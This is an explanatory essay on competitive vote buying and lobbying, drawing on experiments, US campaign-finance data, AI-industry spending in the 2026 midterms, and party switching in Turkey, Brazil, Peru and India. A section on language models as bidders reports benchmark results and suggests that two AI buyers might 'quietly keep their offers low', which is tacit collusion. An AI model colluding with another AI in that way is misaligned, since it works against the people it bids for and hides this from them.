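Suppose the supporter moves first, the opponent is willing to spend up to 12 points, and the members hardly mind how they vote. The supporter should then pay all seven members 3 or 4 points each, for a total of 25. If each member instead dislikes the bill by 19.5 points, it is cheapest to pay a bare majority of four members 32 points each. The table compares five such predictions with what the students did on average.

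| Opponent's willingness to pay | Dislike per member | Members paid, predicted | Members paid, observed | Total offered, predicted | Total offered, observed | Supporter's wins, moving first | Supporter's wins, simultaneous offers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.5 | 7 | 5.6 | 25 | 69 | 80% | 93% |
| 12 | 19.5 | 4 | 4.9 | 128 | 149 | 73% | 75% |
| 60 | 0.5 | 7 | 6.3 | 109 | 126 | 66% | 90% |
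| 60 | 19.5 | 6 | 3.8 | 238 | 141 | 49% | 78% |
| 180 | 19.5 | 0 | 0.7 | 0 | 18 | 0% | 48% |

*The columns on members paid and totals offered are for a supporter who moves first.*

Students bought supermajorities. The average number of members paid differed from the predictions, but the most common number matched them in every case except the fourth. Supporters also offered more when the rival was stronger. When members cared little how they voted, raising the opponent's willingness to pay from 12 to 60 increased the supporter's average offers from 69 to 126. The opponents offered only 19 on average, so most of the increase came from the threat of a counter-offer.

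In the fourth case, about a third of the supporters offered nothing, although a safe coalition would have earned them a profit of 62. Caution may explain some of this. If the opponent bought back three of the six members, the supporter would still owe the other three about 119 and get nothing for it. Staying out therefore made sense if the chance of an opponent overspending was more than about one in three.

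In theory, the supporter should have won every time in the first four cases, but it often lost, mostly because of its own mistakes. In 36 per cent of the opponents' unexpected wins, though, the opponent had paid more than winning was worth to it. Some opponents gave up just one point to win, which suggests that they enjoyed winning for its own sake. Supporters earned most when they offered the predicted total or slightly more, so a buyer who goes first probably needs to offer slightly more than the theoretical minimum.

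The students were less good at levelling offers. In the first four cases, at least 85 per cent of the supporters who paid more than one member levelled their offers, but this only required equal payments. In two further versions, three members liked the bill by 12.5 and four disliked it by 19.5, so levelling meant paying them different amounts. Only about a third of supporters did so. Fehrler and Schneider suspect that many of the offers in the simpler cases were level because paying everyone the same was easy.

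### When neither buyer can see the other's offers

In other sessions, both buyers made their offers simultaneously. They still tended to pay more members when the opponent was stronger or the members disliked the bill less, but several of these differences were too small to be statistically reliable. Across the five cases in the table, Groseclose and Snyder's predictions explained 42 per cent of the variation in how many members the supporter paid when it moved first, but only 10 per cent when offers were simultaneous. For total spending, the figures were 21 and 3 per cent. Fehrler and Schneider concluded in their working paper that most of the results carried over to simultaneous offers, but changed "most" to "many" in the published version (2021).

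The supporter won more often with simultaneous offers in all seven versions. Fehrler and Schneider had expected the reverse, because a first mover who can afford a safe coalition should never lose. The likely reason is that students made mistakes, and an opponent who saw a badly built coalition knew where to attack it. In the last case in the table, a safe coalition would have cost 455, more than the supporter's prize of 300, so a supporter who moved first had no realistic chance. With simultaneous offers, the opponent had to guess, and the supporter won almost half the time.

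With seven members, there are too many possible offers to calculate the equilibria of the simultaneous game, so Fehrler and Schneider also ran sessions with three members. Winning was worth 25 to the supporter and 2 to the opponent. When the members hardly minded how they voted, theory predicted that the supporter would pay all three if it moved first, and an average of 2.25 if offers were simultaneous. Students in that role paid an average of 2.7 members when moving first and 2.4 when offers were simultaneous. When each member's dislike of voting for the supporter's side was set at 4.5, the prediction was two members in both games, and students paid 2.1 and 2.2.

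The students' spending matched the theory less well. In the simultaneous game with hardly any dislike, the theory predicted that the supporter would accept a small risk of losing and offer 2.25 points in total, but students offered 6.7. Secret vote buying is probably closer to this game than to the one in which the opponent sees everything, so predictions of exact spending deserve less trust than predictions about what makes a coalition larger or smaller.

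### Lobbies that bid for only one policy

Bidders have more to do in a menu auction, since a truthful schedule sets a payment for every policy the government might choose. Kirchsteiger and Prat (1999), in *Common Agency and Computational Complexity*, suggested that lobbies use a simpler strategy and offer money for at most one policy. They called an equilibrium of this kind *natural* and showed that one always exists.

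This matters in the earlier choice between policies A, B and the compromise C, where truthful offers led the government to choose C. Suppose instead lobby 1 offers 9 for A, lobby 2 offers 7 for B, and neither offers anything for C. The government chooses A and gains 7. A lobby acting alone would have to offer at least 7 to switch the government to C, but C is worth only 6 to lobby 1 and 5 to lobby 2. Neither has a reason to change its offers, so the compromise fails even though the lobbies could share its benefits in a way that suits both.

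Kirchsteiger and Prat then ran an experiment, published as *Inefficient equilibria in lobbying* (2001), in which natural and truthful offers led to different policies. The policy predicted by natural offers won in 65 per cent of matches, and the one predicted by truthful offers won in less than 5 per cent.

This result comes from one game, and neither prediction was right in roughly 30 per cent of matches. But it is strong evidence against truthful offers, which Grossman and Helpman's model of tariffs relies on. That makes it harder to believe that rival lobbies will steer a government towards the policy that is best for them and the government together. Each lobby may instead back its favourite policy and pay more for it, leaving the government richer than truthful offers would, with a gain of 7 instead of 4 in the example above.

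### Why people spend too much

People in lottery contests usually spend more than Tullock's model predicts, even after a lot of practice, and the rivals' combined spending often exceeds the value of the prize. With two equal rivals, combined spending above the prize's value is more than twice what the model predicts.

The excess is smaller in ordinary auctions, where losers pay nothing. In a second-price auction, the winner pays the second-highest bid, so bidders do best to bid what the prize is worth to them. *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (Shah, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which about half of the people did so and about 40 per cent bid more. Bids averaged around 8 per cent above value.

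The usual explanations for overspending are that people make mistakes, misjudge their chances, enjoy winning, or want to beat the other person. Mistakes clearly play a part, since the students' errors in Fehrler and Schneider's seven-member sessions shrank with experience. But people still overspend in contests after practice, and they have kept contributing to their group's effort even when contributing more reduced their share of the prize and the best choice was to contribute nothing.

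Buyers' bids may also depend on who they think the rival is. *People escalate against a competitor labelled human* (2026) describes an all-pay auction in which two players raised their bids in steps of 5 for a prize of 100 points. Only the player who was behind could give up. People kept raising their bids against a rival labelled human but held back against one labelled an optimising machine. They may have cared less about beating a machine or expected it never to back down. If the second explanation is right, human buyers could give up too early against an AI that is no richer than they are.

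Overspending would benefit the people who receive the money. A weaker side that enjoys the fight would stay out of an all-pay auction less often than the theory predicts, and the stronger side would have to spend more to be sure of winning. The effect may be small when a company has millions at stake and must answer to its finance department, since someone who wastes a few francs for the pleasure of winning might not give up a year's profits for it.

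### Language models as bidders

Some language models already bid almost exactly as theory predicts in simple auctions. Shah and colleagues tested five models and told each to maximise its expected profit. GPT-5-mini, the only one that reasoned at length before each decision, bid very close to equilibrium when each bidder knew what the prize was worth to it. Most of the other models that strayed from theory in second-price auctions bid too little, whereas people tend to bid too much.

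GPT-5-mini did less well when the prize was worth the same to everyone but nobody knew exactly how much. The winner in such an auction is often the bidder who overestimated the prize's value most, a problem known as the *winner's curse*. All five models showed it, and more so when the winner paid its own bid. Rival buyers who are unsure what control of a coalition is worth could make the same mistake.

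Splitting a budget between several votes is harder. *Not Yet* (Dagaev, Ivanov and colleagues, 2026) reports a Colonel Blotto tournament, probably the published experiment closest to vote buying. Each entrant divided 100 campaign trips between nine states, and whoever made more trips to a state won it. The final tournament included 207 strategies from people and 207 from language models. People took the top ten places and won an average of 4.63 states per match, compared with 4.37 for the models.

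People most commonly concentrated on five states, a bare majority, often sending a few trips to the others in case a rival had neglected them. The models more often divided their trips almost equally, which made them easy to beat.

Individual models differ widely from these averages. Judging by the published scores, the average human strategy earned about 238 points from 413 matches. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 294, Grok 4 about 291 and GPT-5 about 277, while several small models scored below 100. So the best models of late 2025 already beat the average person at this game, though not the best people. Developers have released much stronger models since then, so it would be unwise to count on a human advantage now.

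There is even less evidence on contests in which losers also pay. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) reports a search that found no published comparison of language models with people in lottery contests or all-pay auctions. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, had 25 models play 38 games, including an all-pay auction and Colonel Blotto. The models had similar scores on a general index of competitiveness, but those scores do not show whether the models overspend when losers have to pay.

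The models differed widely in how readily they cooperated, mostly in games such as the prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the other. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 71.5 per cent of the time and GPT-5 Nano 1.5 per cent. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time in the first nine rounds but always betrayed its partner in the tenth and last. Two AI buyers might therefore bid against each other or quietly keep their offers low, depending on which models they were. The evidence on the strongest models is limited because Affonso ran each only once in each set-up, against opponents that followed fixed rules.

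### Legislators who always keep their side of the bargain

The computerised legislators in Zurich always voted for the better offer, and both buyers knew their preferences exactly. Party loyalty and fear of prison played no part in their votes, and they never reported a bribe or agreed with colleagues to hold out for more. The buyers ran no legal risk either. These experiments can show how people bid for votes that are certainly for sale, but they provide little evidence about how many real votes are for sale.

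Having people play the sellers can change the results greatly. In *Tacit Lobbying Agreements* (2010), a single lobbyist could transfer money to two election candidates, played by people, in the hope of lower taxes. The lobbying never worked when the three met only once, but it did when they dealt with one another repeatedly, which gave the candidates a reason to return the favour.

Unreliable sellers hurt a buyer who needs every vote more than a buyer who needs only one. Suppose a measure needs the votes of all seven members of a committee, and each bought member independently has a 90 per cent chance of voting as promised. A supporter who has to buy all seven gets every vote only 48 per cent of the time. An opponent who buys one member to block the measure succeeds at least 90 per cent of the time.

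## Spending records when lobbies oppose each other

In the Zurich experiments, students who moved first and could afford a safe coalition offered, on average, between a quarter and a half of what winning was worth to them. American interest groups spend a far smaller share. In 1972 Gordon Tullock asked why there was so little money in American politics. Campaigns cost about $200 million in total, while the government decisions at stake were worth hundreds of billions.

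*Why is There so Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, 2003) shows that political fundraising was still small relative to federal spending in 2000. Candidates, parties and other groups raised about $3 billion for that year's elections, while the federal government spent $2 trillion. Defence contractors and their staff gave $13.2 million, and the government bought $134 billion of equipment and services from the industry, or roughly $10,000 for every dollar given. That ratio exaggerates the return, because contractors have to supply goods and services for the money and would have won much of the business without contributing.

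The sugar subsidy is a better test, since it moves money from consumers to producers. In 1985 the House of Representatives kept it, 267 votes to 146. Ansolabehere and colleagues cite estimates by Stratmann that a $3,000 contribution from the industry almost guaranteed a yes vote, and that without contributions the subsidy would have lost 203 to 210. By these estimates, the industry gained 64 votes for $192,000 and kept a policy worth more than $5 billion to it over five years.

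Switching four votes would have been enough, so on these estimates the industry bought 60 more than it needed. That looks like one of Groseclose and Snyder's supermajorities, but the payments were too small to hold off a serious rival. An opponent could have ended the subsidy by winning back 61 of the 64 members whose votes the money had changed. At a little over $3,000 each, that would have cost less than $200,000, while the subsidy cost consumers about $1.1 billion a year. Either nobody was ready to bid against the industry, or contributions mattered less than Stratmann's estimates imply.

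### Why groups might spend so little

One explanation is that donors can buy little political support. Ansolabehere and colleagues reviewed nearly 40 studies of contributions and votes in Congress. In about three out of four cases, contributions had no statistically significant effect or appeared to reduce support for the donor's position.

They also ran their own test, using the scores that the US Chamber of Commerce gave House members between 1978 and 1994 for voting its way. In a simple comparison, an extra $60,000 from business committees raised a member's score by at most 2 points out of 100, while replacing a Democrat with a Republican raised it by more than 30. When they followed the same legislators over time, the effect of contributions disappeared. The test included contributions from labour unions, so it is hard to argue that union money hid the effect of business money. But recorded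 votes don't show what donors may have gained earlier, when members were drafting a bill or deciding whether to consider it.

Another explanation for low payments is that a buyer who expects to lose to a counter-bid stays out, so the stronger buyer wins cheaply. This could be true of a particular bill, but it is less convincing for the many narrow favours that nobody opposes. If the returns are so high, companies should be rushing to buy those favours. In 2000 only 60 per cent of the 500 largest American companies had a *political action committee*, a fund through which members of a firm or union give to candidates. Only 4 per cent of these committees' contributions to congressional candidates were at or near the legal limit of $10,000. Ansolabehere and colleagues similarly object to models with a single donor, such as Dal Bó's, because such high returns ought to attract other donors.

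Contributions may also buy only access, a hearing with a legislator but not her vote. Committee chairs and party leaders raise more than other members, and business committees give more to likely winners, as donors would if they wanted a hearing from whoever holds office. However, powerful legislators would also collect more if they were extracting money from companies by threatening to regulate them.

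Ansolabehere and colleagues think most political giving is more like charity than investment. Individuals supplied nearly $2.4 billion of the $3 billion raised for the 2000 elections, in gifts averaging about $115, which is too little to buy a favour. A group of 94 top executives at large corporations gave only about 0.05 per cent of their pay, close to the share of national income that went to campaigns. Individuals' donations also weaken interest groups, because a politician who can raise money elsewhere has less reason to change her vote for a lobby's contribution.

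### Ninety-eight issues in Washington

Most lobbying concerns matters that never reach a recorded vote. In *Lobbying and Policy Change*, Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2009) therefore studied a random sample of the issues lobbyists were working on. They chose organisations from official lobbying reports, giving the most active ones the highest chance of selection, and asked a lobbyist at each to name the last federal issue they had dealt with. This produced 98 issues, from trade with China to the fees of social workers in nursing homes. They interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials between 1999 and 2002, and followed each issue for about four years.

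Everyone who wanted the same outcome counted as one side, whether or not they worked together. Most issues had two sides, one seeking a change and the other defending existing policy.

According to the book's synopsis, about 60 per cent of the campaigns failed to change policy, and differences in resources explained less than 5 per cent of the difference between success and failure. A Cato Institute review notes that the link between resources and success was weak for coalitions as well as single groups, and that the measures of resources included contributions and lobbying budgets. Defending the status quo was one of the best single predictors of success. Yackee (2010) points out in another review that when policy did change, the change was often large.

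Existing policy survived partly because officials had little time for most issues, and partly because opposing lobbies blocked each other. It may also reflect earlier contests. If rich groups won those, they now need only defend existing policy, and a study of attempts to change policy will miss much of their influence.

The theory of rival buyers predicts a similar bias. A challenger who moves first and has to get past two chambers and a presidential veto could have three times the defender's money and still lose. A researcher comparing their budgets might wrongly conclude that money was irrelevant. Weak rivals may also stay out, so the contests that take place could be between unusually well-matched rivals.

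But Baumgartner and colleagues also found very few neutral decision-makers waiting to be persuaded, which doesn't fit an auction. About 40 per cent of the major advocates were government officials already working for one side. A lobby with a large budget can't easily buy an official who has been campaigning against it, and doesn't need to buy one who already agrees.

### Paying an opponent before it campaigns

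Counter-lobbying can affect a policy without appearing in any record of spending. In 1993 and 1994, television advertisements featuring a fictional couple called Harry and Louise attacked President Clinton's health reforms, and many people thought the advertisements helped to defeat the reforms. When the Obama administration tried again in 2009, it made a deal with the pharmaceutical industry. Leaked emails quoted by Langtry include a request from the White House chief of staff for new Harry and Louise advertisements, this time in favour of reform, and these aired a week later.

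In another email, a Democratic strategist told an industry lobbyist that he had passed on a warning that the industry's money "would go elsewhere" if the reformers crossed certain lines. The administration dropped a plan to let people re-import cheaper medicines, and the industry promised $80 billion towards wider insurance coverage as well as paying for advertising. The advertising showed the industry's support for the president but not the opposition it had threatened. Spending records therefore understate the effect of rival lobbies, because they miss many of the fights that one side paid to avoid.

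### How congressional leaders gather votes

Presidents and party leaders also compete for votes, offering committee seats, help with campaigns and future favours. They often give these in exchange for a promise they may never use. A member agrees to vote with the leader if her vote is needed, and can otherwise vote as her constituents wish.

Tip O'Neill, a former Speaker of the House, told a story about a congressman in the 1950s who promised his vote on an oil bill to Speaker Sam Rayburn and then regretted it. Rayburn told him to sit in the front row and wait for a signal that he was free to vote the other way. The congressman found thirteen other members there waiting for the same signal.

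A leader with a reserve like this should win many votes narrowly and lose few narrowly. Congressional Quarterly, a publisher that covers Congress, selects the most important votes each year. From 1975 to 1998, the president's side won about 60 per cent of the selected simple-majority votes on which he took a position. In the House, it won 26 of the 34 votes decided by six votes or fewer. In the Senate, it won by one vote 15 times and lost by one vote only three times. Defeats tended to have wider margins than victories, with medians of 69 and 50 votes respectively in the House, presumably because leaders released their reserves once they saw they could not win. Leaders may also have kept bills off the floor when they expected a narrow defeat.

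These narrow victories can be consistent with Groseclose and Snyder's reasoning, even though they expect bare majorities to be rare when buyers compete. A leader can guard against defections with a reserve of promised votes instead of a supermajority. If an opponent wins over two members, the leader calls in two more. Rayburn could have secured 14 more promises than he needed and still won by one vote, so the final count does not show how many members a leader has paid.

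Large majorities are no better evidence for the model. In 1997 and 1998, 324 of the 771 non-procedural votes that passed in the House had more than 300 members in favour. Some of these majorities form because nobody objects, as when Congress names a courthouse. Others form because a bill contains something for almost everyone. In 1998 the House passed a $217.9 billion highway bill by 337 votes to 80, and defence against a rival buyer seems an unlikely reason for that margin. Large majorities are common on obscure matters and uncommon on prominent ones, where a rival is more likely.

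Members can also change the margin after the result is settled. In 1990 a constitutional amendment against flag burning needed a two-thirds vote in the House. When the 144th no vote defeated it, 124 members had yet to vote, and 91 of them voted for the amendment. Many could now please their constituents by supporting it without changing the constitution.

A proper test would require a list of the members a leader paid or promised to pay, and a measure of the opponent's strength. The results would support the model if leaders paid more members than they needed, and still more when they faced a stronger rival, as the students in Zurich did.

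### Rival AI money in the 2026 midterms

Two openly opposed groups of donors have recently formed around American AI policy. They work mainly through *super PACs*, committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. In 2000, political action committees spent only about $20 million on independent campaigning. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, reports that the AI and cryptocurrency industries spent $250 million on the 2026 midterms, though most of it was cryptocurrency money.

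Leading the Future, the first large AI network, started in August 2025 with about $100 million. It wants light regulation and a national law that overrides state laws. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) lists gifts of $25 million each from the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and $25 million from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna.

Public First, a rival network that wants stronger safeguards, followed within months. Sledge (2026) reported in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave Public First $1 million. Anthropic gave millions to an associated nonprofit on condition that the money did not go towards elections.

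Gage counts $27.9 million in spending by the committees that favour light regulation and $44.4 million by those that want more regulation, based on federal filings up to 6 November. The $44.4 million includes spending by several groups besides Public First. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, cites another count that puts the total for both camps at $79 million.

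Leading the Future's large, visible commitment seems to have attracted a rival, since Public First's purpose was to counter the group. In a lottery contest, such a commitment can instead deter rivals. Leading the Future finished the campaign with just over $20 million unspent, so it was not short of money.

The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the state's AI safety law and was seeking the Democratic nomination for a seat in Congress. The table shows this race and some others, using figures from Stan and White.

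| Race | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | Over $8.1m from Leading the Future against Bores, about $15m from Public First for him | Bores lost |
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.1m to $4.8m, depending on the count, for Darline Graham (Republican), mostly from groups linked to Leading the Future | Graham lost |
| Michigan, Senate | Just over $1m for Mike Rogers (Republican) from Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative AI group | Rogers lost |
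| Alabama 2nd District | $960,000 from Public First for Rhett Marques (Republican) in his primary | Marques lost the general election |
| North Carolina 1st District | $509,000 from Leading the Future for Laurie Buckhout (Republican) in her primary, then $612,000 against her from Guardrails Alliance, which wants stronger regulation | Buckhout lost the general election |
| Colorado 8th District | $600,000 from Public First against Gabe Evans (Republican) | Evans lost |

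Bores lost although his supporters spent nearly twice as much as Leading the Future. That is weak evidence that the money was useless, because in Tullock's lottery contest a side that spends $15 million against $8 million still loses about one time in three. It isn't clear what Leading the Future gained, because the winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety. Both networks spent the money on campaigning, and none of it went to the people whose votes they wanted.

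The general election is even harder to interpret. Franzen (2026) reports in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* that Democrats took both chambers, and that at least seven Republican Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts changed hands. Most Republicans backed by either AI camp in the closest races lost, which suggests that their party affiliation hurt them more than their donors did. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, judged that AI decided people's votes only in some local contests. In one poll, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, but Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) note in *AISN #85* that more people named other issues, such as corruption and the cost of living.

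Committees also choose their races, so their win rates can greatly overstate their influence. The cryptocurrency network Fairshake advertised a success rate of about 92 per cent. White (2026) found in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that it had won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. The same caution applies to committees that campaign for regulation. Tomorrow Together, which supports limits on AI and data centres, won all six of its races, but in a year like this a group opposing Republicans could do well without influencing anyone.

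As the campaign went on, the AI networks moved in the same direction. Sledge found that by late October only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections. According to Stan, Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. Money spent there could hardly change the result but might earn some goodwill from the winner, so it looks more like an attempt to buy access than to decide the election.

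The results show that tens of millions of dollars could not guarantee victory in the races donors cared about most, but not how the spending affected politicians it didn't target. White argues that much of the cryptocurrency committees' power comes from legislators' fear of facing them, and that their defeats have weakened it. Yet a legislator who watched Leading the Future spend $8 million against Bores may decide that an AI bill is not worth the trouble, even if she doubts that the money beat him.

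## Bidding for legislators who change party

A party can gain votes in a legislature by recruiting a sitting member from the other side, rather than relying on voters to respond to campaign advertising. Each recruit changes the margin by two votes, because one side loses a vote and the other gains it. When Senator James Jeffords left the Republicans in 2001, control of the evenly divided US Senate passed to the Democrats by a single vote. He had policy disagreements with his old party, but the Democrats also made him chair of the environment committee.

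A recruiting party can offer office, public money for the member's district, help with re-election, or cash, but it can't always deliver what it offers. In 2009 Senator Arlen Specter faced a strong challenger in the Republican primary. Senior Democrats urged him to join their party, which was close to the sixty votes needed to end debate. He switched, and lost the Democratic primary a year later.

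A recruit also does not always vote like the party's other members. In *Out of Step, Out of Party*, Shor (2025) identified 532 party switches by American state legislators between 1974 and 2024. On average, the switchers' positions moved by about two fifths of the usual distance between the parties. A recruit may therefore be worth more for deciding which party governs than for passing that party's most partisan bills.

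### When legislators switch

If parties bid for seats, members should be most in demand when a few of them could bring down a government. In *Mobile Politicians*, Altindag and Mocan (2015) found 254 changes of party in 2,208 terms served by Turkish members of parliament between 1991 and 2011. Belonging to a governing party raised the chance of switching by about seven percentage points on average. The effect was larger when the government's majority was slim, and disappeared once the government held about 25 seats more than half of parliament's 550.

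Opposition parties may have offered more to members whose departure could topple a government. But Altindag and Mocan observed no offers, and five parliaments provide only a handful of governments to compare. Members might also leave a weak government because they expect voters to punish it.

In Turkey, much of the reward for switching parties seems to have been a safer seat. Parties rank their candidates in each district, and those lower on the list win seats only if the party does well. Members elected from second place were 2.3 percentage points more likely to switch than those elected from first place. Switchers tended to get more promising places on their new party's list at the next election, and they were slightly more likely than other members to win again.

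Brazilian deputies switched far more often. Desposato (2006), in *Parties for Rent?*, counted 262 switches in the 1991–1994 legislature, about one for every two seats. He then modelled each deputy's choice of party month by month. The table shows how likely a deputy was to choose the first of two parties that differed in only one respect.

| Difference between the two parties | Chance of choosing the first |
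|---|---|
| Close to the deputy's own views, rather than at the other end of the spectrum | 86% |
| Governor's party rather than opposition, voters with little education | 79% |
| Governor's party rather than opposition, well-educated voters | 53% |
| Deputy's votes enough to win a seat, rather than too few | 71% |
| In the president's cabinet rather than in opposition | 68% |

Governors control jobs and building projects, which matter most to voters in poor areas. Party leaders controlled good committee posts, but these did not stop members from leaving the party.

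Brazilian presidents also used public money to build supermajorities, because members of the governing parties were often reluctant to vote for painful economic reforms. A government may therefore keep recruiting legislators even when it already has a comfortable majority.

*Dealing in Discipline* (Heller and Mershon, 2008) found that one in four Italian deputies changed party between 1996 and early 2000, compared with 20 switches in the US Congress in the fifty years to 1997. *The Time Path of Legislative Party Switching* (Pinto, 2015) found that Italian members were more likely to switch while parties were forming governments or negotiating budgets. Parties have the most to hand out at those times, but Pinto concluded that policy was the main motive. Couto et al. (2024) likewise found that Brazilian senators switched mainly because their views differed from their party's. A member who already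 prefers the other party may need little or no payment to switch.

These researchers did not count how many parties were bidding for the same member. The Turkish results suggest that narrow margins encourage switching, but it is not known whether having more bidders does too.

### Recorded prices in Peru

Actual prices rarely become public. The best record comes from Peru, where Vladimiro Montesinos, President Alberto Fujimori's secret-police chief, kept receipts for his bribes and filmed himself paying them. *How to Subvert Democracy* (McMillan and Zoido, 2004) uses this record to compare what he paid for different kinds of support.

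| Group | Typical payment per month | Estimated total per month |
|---|---|---|
| Legislators | $5,000 to $20,000 | Under $300,000 |
| Senior judges | $5,000 to $10,000 | About $250,000, partly guesswork |
| Owners of the three main television channels | $500,000 to $1.5 million | Over $3 million for all channels |

In the 2000 election, Fujimori's party won 51 of the 120 seats in Congress, ten short of a majority. Montesinos recruited twelve opposition members to join it, and five more to stay in their own parties as informants. Monthly prices are recorded for nine of the twelve switchers, and those nine together received $180,000. One of them got $50,000 after three weeks of bargaining. A legislator's official salary was about $4,500 a month, plus the same amount for expenses.

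Montesinos needed only 17 of the 69 opposition members, more than that were willing to sell, and there is no sign that anyone bid against him. His two surplus recruits, whom McMillan and Zoido compare to Groseclose and Snyder's supermajorities, would not have held off a serious rival. The government had 63 members and would have lost its majority if three had left, and a rival could have matched the pay of those three for about $60,000 a month. But the surplus did stop any single recruit from holding out for more on the grounds that the majority depended on him.

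Montesinos also had to make sure that the legislators he recruited kept their side of the bargain, since no court would enforce it. He paid them monthly, so anyone who left would lose future income. They signed a receipt, a request to join Fujimori's party and a pledge of support. The videos would also incriminate them if the arrangement ever became public.

Television cost more partly because Montesinos needed every widely watched channel. A hostile report on any one of them could damage the government even if he had bought the rest, so each owner could demand a large share of what silence was worth. Audience size also mattered. The most popular channel received $1.5 million a month, while Channel 9 got $50,000 for dismissing two journalists. The owners were also richer than judges or legislators, so a few thousand dollars would hardly have tempted them.

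Baruch Ivcher, the majority owner of Channel 2, later said he had refused $19 million for a veto over his news programmes. The government took away his citizenship, so he could no longer own a channel, and a judge gave control to shareholders who cooperated with Montesinos. A buyer with state power can therefore respond to a refusal with force, although in this case doing so led to protests in Lima and condemnation abroad.

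Montesinos did not buy off one cable station, Channel N. It had only tens of thousands of subscribers, and its owners may have valued their reputation too much to sell. In September 2000, opposition politicians obtained a stolen video of Montesinos paying a congressman, Alberto Kouri, $15,000 to change party. Channel N showed it repeatedly, activists put up large screens in the streets, and the channels that Montesinos had bought soon broadcast it too. The government collapsed, and Fujimori resigned by fax from Japan.

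One outlet that had not been bought was enough to undo purchases worth millions of dollars a month, but the government was already weak after a rigged election and two years of poor growth. Exposure does not always bring down a leader. In Ukraine, President Leonid Kuchma survived the release of secret recordings that same year, despite protests by thousands of people.

### India's anti-defection law

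In 1985 India amended its constitution to stop legislators from changing sides. As the Vidhi Centre for Legal Policy's *Anatomy of India's Anti-Defection Law* explains, members can lose their seats if they leave their party voluntarily or vote against its instructions. The law originally exempted groups that split from their party or merged with another.

India's anti-defection law used to exempt legislators from disqualification if at least a third of their party's legislators split off together. According to Vajiram & Ravi's *Testing the Limits of Anti-Defection Law*, Parliament abolished this exemption in 2003 because politicians had systematically used it to engineer defections. The law still exempts mergers supported by at least two thirds of a party's legislators.

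In a party of 60 legislators, a buyer once needed 20 to leave together in a split, and now needs 40 to leave together in a merger. The party can therefore block the buyer by keeping 21 members, where it once had to keep 41. If the members have no views of their own and the buyer has to commit first, the buyer's hurdle factor rises from about 1.5 to 2.9.

It isn't settled whether two thirds of the legislators can bring about a merger by themselves. Mukherji (2026), in *How India's anti-defection law facilitates defection*, points out that the law's text also refers to a merger of the original party, which includes its organisation outside the legislature. LiveLaw's *Anti-Defection Law* (2026) raises the same question about a dispute in the Aam Aadmi Party in April 2026.

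Members can also avoid the anti-defection law by resigning. PRS Legislative Research's *The limits of anti-defection* describes how 15 members of the Karnataka state assembly resigned in July 2019, after which the chief minister lost a confidence vote. The opposition Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) had 105 members, too few for a majority in the 224-member assembly until those 15 left. The BJP later nominated most of the defectors in by-elections, and several who won became ministers.

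A resignation changes the margin by one vote, half as much as a switch of party, so a buyer who relies on resignations needs more people. To bring down a government that leads by 117 seats to 107, a buyer needs six members to switch or eleven to resign. Each of the eleven will also want compensation for the risk of losing the by-election.

In March 2020, 22 legislators resigned and brought down the government of Madhya Pradesh in much the same way. In Maharashtra in 2022, about 40 of the Shiv Sena party's 55 legislators followed Eknath Shinde in a revolt against their own chief minister, and Shinde replaced him.

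### Why legislators end up in hotels

During these contests, party leaders often move legislators to hotels. The Karnataka rebels stayed in Mumbai, and Shinde's group went to Surat and then to Guwahati, on the other side of the country. Isolating the legislators makes it harder for a rival to outbid a buyer who has already made offers. Isolation also holds a faction together until it is large enough to claim a merger, since anyone who leaves the party before then risks losing her seat.

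Telephones make the isolation imperfect. A hotel stay is also poor evidence of a bribe, because leaders move loyal members too.

Losing parties regularly allege that defectors took large sums, and the winners deny it. The nominations and ministries that defectors later received in Karnataka are public, but they do not prove that anyone agreed on them in advance, since a party may want to reward useful allies anyway.

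Court cases have not settled much either. In 2000 a trial court convicted the former prime minister P. V. Narasimha Rao over bribes to members of parliament before a no-confidence vote in 1993, but a higher court acquitted him in 2002. The Supreme Court had ruled in 1998 that members who took a bribe and then voted as agreed were immune from prosecution, and reversed that ruling only in 2024. The evidence from Peru is much stronger because it includes receipts, videos and a former prime minister's confession that he took an extra $30,000 a month.

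Indian law also limits how many ministerial posts buyers can offer. Ajmal IAS Academy notes that since 2003 ministers may make up no more than 15 per cent of a house. In an assembly of 224, the limit is 33 ministers.

The penalties, however, depend on the Speaker, who usually comes from the governing side. Roy explains in *Anti-defection law for independent legislators* that the law sets no deadline for the Speaker's decision, and critics have accused Speakers of bias both when they decided quickly and when they waited for years. The Supreme Court has said three months should be enough. A government with a friendly Speaker can effectively offer defectors extra time in their seats, which its rivals cannot match.

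### Whether such laws stop purchases or move them

The Italian Senate provides an unusually good test of rules against defection because the lower house adopted none. The Senate approved its rules in December 2017, and they took effect with the new legislature in 2018. A new parliamentary group had to represent a party that had run in the last election and won seats, and committee leaders who changed party would lose their posts. Pinto (2023), in *Anti-defection rules and party switching in the Italian Parliament*, compared 77 senators with 194 deputies, all of whom had served both before and after the change, and also compared all the members of the two houses after it.

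The rules did not reduce switching or the formation of new groups. In 2019 the former prime minister Matteo Renzi left his party with a group of senators, and they met the new requirement by recruiting the Socialist Party's only senator. Their need for him presumably made him worth much more to them than his one vote. The timing of switches did change, and senators moved mostly when governments were forming or falling. Because the rules made switching harder, senators may have waited until they had more to gain.

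Pinto also cites Nikolenyi's research on Israel, where an anti-defection law led legislators to leave in groups more often but did not reduce switching. Nikolenyi nevertheless concluded from India, Israel and New Zealand that such laws can protect governments against splits and mass defections.

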